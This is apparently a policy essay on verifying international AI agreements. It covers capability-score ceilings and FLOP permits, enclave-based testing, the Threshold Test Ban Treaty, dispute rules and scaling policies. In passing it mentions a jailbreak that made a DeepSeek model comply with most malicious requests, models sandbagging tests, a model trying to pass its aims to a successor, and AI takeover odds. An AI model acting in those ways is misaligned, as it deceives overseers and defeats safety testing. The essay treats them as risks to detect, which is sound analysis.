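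The best American model did better than DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. It also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. The American commerce secretary presented the results as a sign of American leadership and warned against relying on foreign AI.

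A Chinese official would have little reason to accept the capability results as a treaty measurement, though they may well be accurate, because the same document served as an argument for buying American. DeepSeek and the Chinese government also had no agreed way to inspect the transcripts or demand a joint retest.

A low Chinese score suited Washington in 2025, but a ceiling on scores would give it a reason to prefer a high one. CAISI could honestly get a higher score by spending a few more weeks on elicitation. China could do the same with American models if it had access to them, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the parameters of their best models or offer their services in China. An agreement would not last long if one side could test everything and the other almost nothing, so the states would need a way to test closed models.

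### Testing a model without seeing its parameters

Some processors have a protected area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, which keeps data encrypted so that even the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read it. In principle, a state could use one to test a rival's model without seeing the model, and without showing the rival its questions:

1. The two states agree on a test program and record its hash.
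2. The developer supplies the model's parameters in encrypted form, and the testing state supplies encrypted questions.
3. The chip loads the program and issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that contains the program's hash.
4. Each side checks that the hash is the agreed one, then releases its decryption key to the enclave and nowhere else.
5. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases the score. The chip then erases everything else.

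The states would also record a hash of the model's parameters, so that inspectors could later check that the model running in the developer's data centres was the one that had passed.

Small versions of this have worked. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with AISI and Anthropic on an Nvidia H100, using a small public model as a stand-in. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues at Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits and used it to run standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. A frontier gate would be much more demanding because the model would be spread over many chips and have to work for hours with tools, and each tool is another way for information to get out.

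The protection is also weaker against a government than against an ordinary thief. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server extracts its attestation keys using equipment that costs less than $1,000. The state hosting the test would have that access and could easily afford the equipment, so it could use the keys to forge the chip's signed statement. China would also have to trust American chip companies, since they install the keys. The states could run each test on hardware from both countries, or in a sealed room that both guard, and destroy the machines afterwards. That would cost little compared with a frontier training run.

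The loss of information is harder to fix. The institutes found their scoring error in 2024 by reading each other's logs, and an enclave that releases only a score would have hidden it. The states could first debug the test program on an openly available model, where neither has anything to hide, and then let the enclave release a random 5% of the transcripts from the real test. Testers would also want to fine-tune the model inside the enclave to bring out hidden abilities, so the enclave would need enough computing power to train the model as well as question it.

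Checking a FLOP limit also needs new technology, but less of it depends on the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI, including security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested, according to the paper. Much of it would work for either compute limits or capability scores, since the same devices could show that a company had trained within its FLOP limit or that it was running only approved models.

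The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends a government and industry consortium to build verification tools, hardware to test them on, prize competitions and one fully verifiable data centre. These would have to exist before limits based on either compute or capability scores could work well between rivals.

FLOP counts also have errors. Inspectors might know how many chips a developer used and for how long, but not what fraction of their rated speed the chips reached. If they assume 50% when it was 30%, they overstate the run's compute by a factor of 1.7. On the usual slope, that is an error of about 2.4 index points, which is about as large as the guard band for a capability test.

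The main advantage of compute is that a suspicious state can do some of the checking alone. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies search for chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use and by using informants, and IFP wants American agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's help. Satellites can also spot large data centres, but a state can't measure the capability score of a rival's closed model without the rival's cooperation.

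### A treaty that capped a measured result

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the best example of rival states disputing a measurement. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974, and both governments said they would respect its 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests from March 1976. But the treaty only came into force in December 1990, largely because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions well enough.

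An underground explosion shakes the ground like an earthquake. Seismologists thousands of kilometres away can record the waves that travel through the Earth's interior, calculate a magnitude, and convert it into a yield with an equation of the form

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

Here m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a is a constant that depends on the rock around and beneath the test site. For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, seismologists came to use about 4.45 for a.

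American scientists had worked out the relationship from their own tests, mostly in Nevada. The rock deep below Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy. Kazakhstan lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so the same explosion produces a larger magnitude there. An American who applied the Nevada constant to a Soviet test would overestimate the size of the explosion.

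A 150-kiloton explosion near Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of

4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ 150 = 6.08.

Suppose the Nevada constant is 0.35 lower, at 4.10. The analyst then calculates

Y = 10^((6.08 − 4.10) / 0.75) ≈ 440 kilotons.

Seismologists disagreed about the size of the bias in estimates of Soviet test yields, but 0.35 magnitude units is typical of the later figures. With that bias, a legal Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit would look almost three times as large, and a 51-kiloton test would appear to be right at the limit. If the bias had been 0.2, the 150-kiloton test would have looked like 277 kilotons.

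American officials corrected for part of this, so the argument was about how much to correct. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations, though it called the evidence ambiguous. Many seismologists outside the government thought that the correction was too small and that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth.

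The treaty required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have let each side calibrate its instruments. But the exchange would happen only on ratification, and American critics opposed ratification because they couldn't verify the yields.

Scientists and then governments found ways around this. In 1986 American seismologists working with a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up instruments near Semipalatinsk by agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In August and September 1988 the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured one explosion at the other's test site. The visitors recorded the seismic waves and also put a cable in the ground close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and electrical pulses showed how fast it was getting shorter.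 A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster, and the result doesn't depend on the rock hundreds of kilometres below. The governments also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site.

A new protocol in June 1990 made such visits a right for any test planned above 50 kilotons. The host could fit a device to the visitors' cables that let them record the yield without learning anything about the bomb's design. An enclave that releases only a score uses much the same idea. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, two months before the treaty came into force.

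An AI agreement could copy the joint experiment almost directly. Each state would pick a domestic model with public parameters, and both would test both models. Any consistent difference between their results would be the bias, and they could look for its cause or subtract it. They should do this before they sign, to avoid repeating the problem of 1974.

The two sides also recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as a violation, although either side could ask for consultations about them. Capability steps would need a similar allowance, because even careful developers will sometimes overshoot. The allowance would also have to include rules about what happens to a model that slightly exceeds the limit, because the model, unlike an explosion, still exists afterwards.

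The comparison also fails in other ways. A kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, which both sides had agreed on before they argued about how to measure it, and capability points have no equivalent. The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same from one test to the next, so one correction worked for years, whereas the bias in a capability test can change with every new model or harness. A model may also recognise a test and underperform, which a bomb can't do. And the seismic waves from Soviet tests reached American instruments without Soviet cooperation. Even with these advantages, the two governments took sixteen years to agree on how to measure an explosion.

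### When two results conflict

Suppose the ceiling is 161 and both states follow the agreed method, but one scores a model at 159 and the other scores it at 163. Somebody then has to decide whether the model is legal.

Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China raise a ceiling together, leaves such decisions to bargaining. The critical essay on *AI 2040* that objected to the telephone quarrel between the two presidents argues that this misses the main purpose of an agreement, which is to narrow what the parties can fight over. The essay's example is the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to produce outcomes that differ from what raw power would dictate. The essay also argues that the gap is probably not an oversight, since any procedure the United States would accept is likely to be unacceptable to China. If only two states vote, nobody can break a tie,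 and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

The danger is greater in Plan A because each side could destroy the other's chips. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar gives a fairly clear signal of incoming missiles. In the discussion below the essay, its author says the signal for AI would be more like a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that something had probably been launched. A government might also threaten to destroy chips for reasons unrelated to AI.

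One of Plan A's designers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and had deliberately chosen little. The designer thought that openness about research and governments' threat to each other's chips would already be a large improvement on the present, even if governments had to improvise in each case, and said the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The critic answered that the lack of a procedure might keep leaders from signing, since they would be putting their economies at a rival's mercy.

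The designer has a fair point about the alternative, because governments that can see each other's research are better placed to bargain. But the reply is less convincing for a ceiling based on scores. Test results near a ceiling will often conflict for statistical reasons, and two presidents can't settle each case by telephone. The World Trade Organization is a mixed example, because formal procedures depend on the great powers' continued support too. Its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

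For routine conflicts, the states could agree on a default rule. The table assumes that each state's result has an independent standard error of 1.5 points and that inspectors compare the final figure directly with the ceiling of 161, without a guard band:

| Which result counts | Chance that a model at 160 fails | Chance that a model at 162 passes |
|---|---|---|
| The higher of two | 44% | 6% |
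| The average of two | 17% | 17% |
| The lower of two | 6% | 44% |
| The middle of three | 16% | 16% |

Using the higher of the two states' scores is the safest choice if both states are honest, but it gives each a veto over the other's models. A state that reports a rival's model six points too high can block any model above 155, even if its other measurements are perfect. Using the lower score would let the developer's own government get a model at 167 approved by reporting it six points too low.

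Averaging two results only halves the effect of a false one. The middle of three results is much harder to manipulate, because one dishonest tester can't move it outside the range of the other two. Using it requires a third tester that both states accept and that has the skill to test frontier models. Singapore is a plausible candidate, since its AI Safety Institute led part of the joint exercises and the country has tolerable relations with both states. The institute has continued to work on the weak points in scoring, and its *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* describes a later exercise on the differences between automated and human marking.

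A third tester would also make collusion harder. If an American and a Chinese model reach the gate in the same month, the two governments could agree to test each other's models leniently. Both would get a stronger model, and countries with no vote would share the risk.

The states also need a rule for the period while a dispute is unresolved. If the model has to wait, the objecting state gains from delay. At the earlier pace of 15 index points a year, a four-month dispute would delay five points of progress. Automatic approval after a deadline would instead give the developer's government a reason to stall. A reasonable compromise would be to let the objector stop a model for 30 days, after which the objection would lapse unless the third tester had reproduced the high score. Scher and colleagues use the same period for urgent limits in their draft treaty. Each state could also have a fixed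 number of objections a year, to encourage it to save them for serious cases.

For the separate limits on hacking and biological weapons, the higher of two results is probably the better default despite the veto, because wrongly approving a dangerous model may be impossible to undo, while wrongly blocking a safe one delays its use by some months. More errors in both directions are acceptable in the general index, particularly while the ceiling is well below any level that people fear.

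### What the United States and China have discussed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments don't fully agree on terminology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

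Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the US-China talks to produce a system for reporting incidents rather than shared rules on AI. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, says that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. This threshold is much easier to negotiate than a capability ceiling, because reporting an incident doesn't require anyone to give up a model.

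On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest their dialogue has publicly come to capability measures. However, Bessent was speaking before the meeting, and exchanging practices would fall far short of accepting each other's scores.

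Bessent announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article's account of the meeting mentions neither shared tests nor a capability limit. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China. A day earlier, Trump had told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. That position rules out a treaty based on FLOP as much as one based on capability scores.

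IFP recommends a more modest use for the dialogue, in which the United States and China would write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and start preparing ways to verify them. A joint test of two openly available models, one from each country, would fit this recommendation without requiring a treaty or revealing secrets. In 2024, three institutes completed a similar exercise in about two months.

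## Can compute and capability be combined in one scheme?

States that don't fully trust each other's test scores could use chip counts as a second check. AI companies have combined the two units since 2023, using compute to decide when to test a model and the test results to decide what happens next. An agreement could also convert a capability ceiling into a compute permit for each training run, or limit the share of a company's compute that goes to building better models.

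### Compute decides when to test

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 with help from METR, and OpenAI followed in December with a framework of similar structure, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024. Each company planned to retest its models whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple. OpenAI's multiple was the smallest. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes its promise to test "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". On the slope used earlier, the multiples correspond to these gains in index points:

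| Company | Growth in effective compute before a retest | Index points | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023) | 2× | 3.2 | None stated with the multiple |
| Anthropic (2023, 2025) | 4× | 6.4 | Three months, later six |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | 6× | 8 | Three months of fine-tuning progress |

Even OpenAI's doubling is slightly larger than the three-point step in the earlier examples, so a model could cross a whole step between two tests.

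Compute set when OpenAI tested a model but did not affect the results, which determined what the company could do next. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each danger, such as hacking or biological weapons, as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop a model further only if it rated high or lower.

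Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined effective compute by a model's performance on relevant tasks. A fourfold increase meant the improvement that the baseline model would have gained from four times the training compute. Anthropic would therefore measure the increase by testing the model and express it in units of compute, so its fourfold trigger was already a capability step. It planned to track this measure during pre-training, on subjects such as programming and science. It had no comparable measure for fine-tuning and better prompting, so six months of such improvements would also require new tests.

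In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that the company had only promised to check "routinely" whether it was time for a full test. The critic wanted a firm commitment to a full test every six months, and an Anthropic employee disputed the criticism. A treaty could avoid this argument by setting dates for the tests.

Two other rules in the 2025 policy resemble a stepwise agreement. If a model tested just below a dangerous level, the executive in charge of the policy could limit the next increase to less than fourfold until stronger safeguards were ready. If a model needed better security than Anthropic could yet provide, the company would not train another one as capable. It would monitor new models during pre-training and pause any that reached the first model's capability. The first model's capability would therefore be a ceiling, though Anthropic could raise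 it on its own by improving its security.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) no longer sets a multiple for testing. The company now reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. Google DeepMind dropped its sixfold figure in 2025 and now tests regularly, with a margin for progress between tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of dangerous capability. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian law, applies to models the company has released and to some that it uses internally. A trigger tied to release comes too late for a stepwise agreement, which needs one that applies during training.

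OpenAI's recent practice is closer to what an agreement would need. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company held back its largest planned RL run while it trained and tested smaller ones. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI also requires monitoring of all RL and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Using an existing model as the threshold avoids arguments about points, but someone still has to decide which models match it.

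OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A treaty could remove this excuse by holding every developer to the same trigger.

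### From a score to a compute permit

METR's template for companies behind the frontier requires more than retesting. The company develops scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed each score limit, and discusses the forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months. Before scaling up a leading model, it must also write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the next round of training won't reach a dangerous level of capability before the necessary protections are in place. A third party must approve the safety case, and the company can't train beyond the point it covers.

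In an agreement, the same calculation would produce a compute permit. If the old model scored C₀ with F₀ FLOP and the developer aims for a score of T, the permit is

F = (F₀ / g) × 2^((T − C₀) / 3.2),

where g is how many times more efficient the developer's methods have become, and 3.2 is the number of index points per doubling of compute. Suppose the old model scored 158 with 5e26 FLOP and the target is 161. If methods haven't changed, the permit is 9.6e26 FLOP. If they are three times as efficient it is 3.2e26, and if they are ten times as efficient it is 9.6e25.

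Inspectors could then enforce the permit by counting chips and hours, and the two states would argue about how to convert capability into compute before the run, when nobody has a finished model to lose. The permit also limits the damage from bad tests, because the run ends when the compute is used up, even if every checkpoint test underestimated the model's capability.

However, a developer with a better training recipe gets a smaller permit, so it has a reason to show inspectors a worse recipe and switch to the better one later. Inspectors could look for a switch in the training logs, and a switch would also push checkpoint scores above the forecast. The permit also needs a separate allowance for RL, because RL can produce a gain like DeepSeek R1-Zero's in mathematics with too little compute to come near a limit on total FLOP.

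METR's template has a sensible way to choose the target. For each danger, the company publishes an early-warning score, below which it is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and its best estimate of how a truly dangerous model would score. Setting a permit's target below the early-warning score leaves the gap between the two scores as a margin. Under the template, if the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting its full tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development until it can.

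### Reserving shares of compute

One of the AI Futures Project's options for pacing American AI regulates how a company divides its compute, without limiting any single model. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run existing models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

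The safety research has to be public because auditors would struggle to tell safety work from capabilities work. If a company used the safety share to improve its models, it would pay for the research and its competitors would get the results. Auditors would mainly need to check that the company had published the work, with exceptions for things like code that reveals a model's design. The project would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked. Even then, the project assumes the published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute.

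A 5% limit is tight at first. A company with 100,000 A100 chips could use 5,000 of them for this work, and even at full rated speed they would take just over ten years to complete a 5e26 FLOP run. But the limit loosens as the company buys more chips. If its stock grows fourfold, 5% of the new stock provides as much compute as 20% of the old stock did, and the government would have to cut the share to 1.25% to hold research compute constant.

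The AI Futures Project therefore wants the government to measure frontier capabilities, perhaps with an index like the ECI, and adjust the shares when progress is too fast, but it gives no formula. Suppose the government wanted a rise of at most six points a year, checked every quarter, and cut the shares after any rise of more than 1.5 points. If each measurement has a standard error of 1.5 points, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so noise would cause many of the cuts. Annual checks would be more reliable, but a company's models could improve a great deal before the government reacted.

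The AI Futures Project also points out that a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful later, when the dangers are greater and better AI systems can help with safety research. A government could tighten the shares as scores rise, but it would then rely more heavily on the scores.

One advantage of shares is that governments could use them to resume training gradually after a halt. They could start by requiring companies to use 100% of their compute for customers, which stops frontier training, and then lower the figure. Some progress would continue even at 100%, because people would keep making models cheaper to run, and companies might have generated training data in advance. Since this scheme doesn't prohibit any capability score, shares would work better for limiting the speed of progress between gates than for defining the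 step itself.

### One complete step

Suppose an agreement combines compute permits with capability tests, and the best model before a one-year halt used 5e26 FLOP.

Testers from both states first retest that model with the best tools built for it during the halt. They use enough questions to reduce the standard error to 0.6 points. The model scores 158, and the parties set the ceiling six points higher, at 164. With a guard band of one point, the pass mark is 163.

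A developer then applies for a compute permit. It plans to reuse its old algorithms and data, and inspectors accept, based on its small runs, that its forecast has an error of only one point. To have a 95% chance of passing, it has to aim for a score of 161.1, which allows 9.8e26 FLOP, almost twice the old model's compute. The permit requires RL to stay at the same share of total compute as before.

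If the developer had instead chosen methods from the halt year that are three times as efficient but have a forecast error of two points, it would have to aim for a score of 159.6, and its permit would be for 2.3e26 FLOP. The gain it could plan for would fall from 3.1 points to 1.6, so the rule favours developers whose methods are predictable.

Halfway through the run, the developer finishes a copy of the model for a checkpoint test. The forecast for this point was 157.9, but the copy scores 160. The test is more precise than the forecast, so inspectors give it nearly three times the weight and now expect the full run to end at about 162.6. That is below the pass mark, but not by enough for a 95% chance of passing. They cut the permit to 8e26 FLOP, which lowers the expected score to 161.7.

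After post-training comes the final test, with a common harness and the developer's own. The model scores 160.9 with the common harness and 162.2 with the developer's, and the higher score counts. It also stays below the separate limits on hacking and biological weapons. Inspectors then compare the score with the compute log:

| Compute | Score | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the permit | Within the pass mark | The run went as planned | Approve |
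| Within the permit | Above the pass mark | The recipe was better than forecast | Return to an earlier checkpoint and retest |
| Above the permit | Within the pass mark | The developer broke the permit | Withhold approval and investigate |
| Above the permit | Above the pass mark | The developer broke both limits | Remove the model and suspend the licence |

This model passes, but the compute log would also have helped inspectors spot a suspiciously low score. A score of 157 would have been nearly five points below the expected score, far more than measurement error could explain. Either the training had gone badly or something was holding the score down, so inspectors would have had good reason to look for sandbagging. With only a capability ceiling, they would have had no such warning, because any low score passes. This cross-check is probably the best argument for using both units.

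People then use the model for some months while reviewers look for problems. If the review goes well, the parties set the next ceiling six points above the measured score, at 168.2. Adding six points to the old ceiling instead would give 170 and let capability rise by almost eight points in one step. The developer also has to correct its forecasts, because the model scored two points higher than originally forecast for 8e26 FLOP.

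Each stage still has errors that neither unit removes:

| Stage | What compute adds | What testing adds | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A known starting point for forecasts | The score from which the step counts | About one point in either direction |
| Permit | A limit that inspectors can count | Small-run scores for the conversion | The trend may not hold at full size |
| Checkpoints | How much of the run is left | Early warning of a fast rise | Jumps between tests, especially in RL |
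| Final test | An expected score for comparison | The score that decides the outcome | Abilities that no tester brought out |
| After approval | Almost nothing | Retests with newer tools | Gains between retests |

The example also assumes small errors in the developer's forecast and the testers' measurements. With the larger errors used earlier, 1.5 points for the test and 2 for the forecast, a six-point step would leave no room for any planned gain. The combined scheme depends on better tests and familiar training recipes as much as a scheme based on either unit alone does.

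### What builds up behind a limit

While an agreement holds capability down, developers may keep acquiring the means to raise it. Under Plan A, the most visible of these is chips. The plan pauses software progress from about 2030, while the world's stock of compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, says in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040.

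Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and a joint body decides which are too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms build up too, and a country that left the deal could use all of them at once.

A simple calculation shows how the build-up depends on the limit. Suppose an agreement lasts two years without raising its limit, chips grow fourfold a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year. Then the agreement ends and a developer uses everything available in one run:

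| Limit during the two years | Gain while it holds | Sudden gain when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | None | 23 points (144× effective compute) |
| FLOP cap on each run | 10 points (9×) | 13 points (16×) |
| Capability ceiling and a freeze on chips | None | 10 points (9×) |
| FLOP cap and a freeze on chips and algorithms | None | None |

At 15 points a year, 23 points is about a year and a half of progress. A FLOP cap leaves less of the algorithmic gain unused because developers have already applied the better algorithms in legal runs, but this also means capability has risen by 10 points without anyone's approval. If some improvements work only in very large runs, some of the gain would stay unused under a FLOP cap too. The table doesn't account for AI systems that speed up research, so it understates the danger that Forethought describes.

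Plan A's remedy is to destroy the new chips if the deal fails. As 80,000 Hours explains, each country would control kill switches for the other's data centres, or the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Forethought mainly doubts whether anyone would destroy them. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own and much of its economy with them. It would also fall further behind, because under Plan A China has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much in the stored chips that would survive.

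Forethought leans towards starting with the opposite arrangement, in which countries freeze the number of chips and raise capability slowly through better software. Countries can lift a freeze later, but nobody will want to destroy valuable chips once they exist. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that larger models may be safer than cleverer ones, since they can do more of their reasoning in text that people can read. A reader of the essay objected that software progress is also less predictable and harder to govern. That objection is serious for a scheme with compute permits, because every change in algorithms makes the conversion from points to FLOP less reliable.

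Regular steps would reduce the build-up of unused chips and methods, because developers could use some of them at each gate. Reviewers could also estimate at each gate how far every developer would get in six months if the agreement ended that day. If that estimate grew from one gate to the next, the parties could stop adding chips before raising the ceiling again.

### Limiting risk directly

Governments care about FLOP and index points only because both are related to the chance of a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as a compromise, since risk itself is harder to measure. Aviation regulators can limit the risk per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but there are no such records for frontier AI.

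The AI Futures Project thinks the best system in principle would limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would have the same access to each company as its employees. They would study the company's safety case and estimate the chance that its work over the coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

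That figure comes from an example in which AI, at full speed, would take a year and a half to get from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that AI systems take over irreversibly. The AI Futures Project supposes that the rule could reduce that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three companies, that allows each a risk of roughly 1% a month, and their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months if the risks are independent. The AI Futures Project calls the limit enormously high, and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An agreement that included China could aim for a much lower limit, since neither country would have to stay ahead of an unrestricted rival.

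Under a risk limit, companies would get credit for safety measures that don't count under a compute or capability limit. A company could lower its assessed risk by using an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but easier to supervise. If the company caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor, the company would have to withdraw that model and fix the problem, whereas a slower pace would only delay the consequences. Companies with a strong safety case could also move faster when it was safe.

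The AI Futures Project acknowledges several weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and it is hard to build an institution that resists such pressure. A badly run system could displace rules that are harder to game. Assessors looking only a few months ahead might not give companies enough reason to invest in long-term safety research. A hostile government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Nobody could prove the bias because the results depend on judgment, whereas the evidence is much clearer when an official ignores a breach of a compute rule.

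Anthropic has moved away from fixed safety levels and towards arguments for safety, and acknowledges that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. This would be a severe problem between rival states. It might be workable to use risk assessments to inform the size of the next step, and a capability score and a compute permit to enforce it. Negotiators would then argue about risk before each step, and inspectors would have numbers to check during it.

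If the assessments decided compliance directly, a single assessor could have too much influence. Suppose five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 1% and 6%. The average is 1.7%, so the company would fail a 1% limit even though four of the five estimates are within it. If the fifth assessor came from a rival government, the company could not show whether the 6% was an honest estimate.
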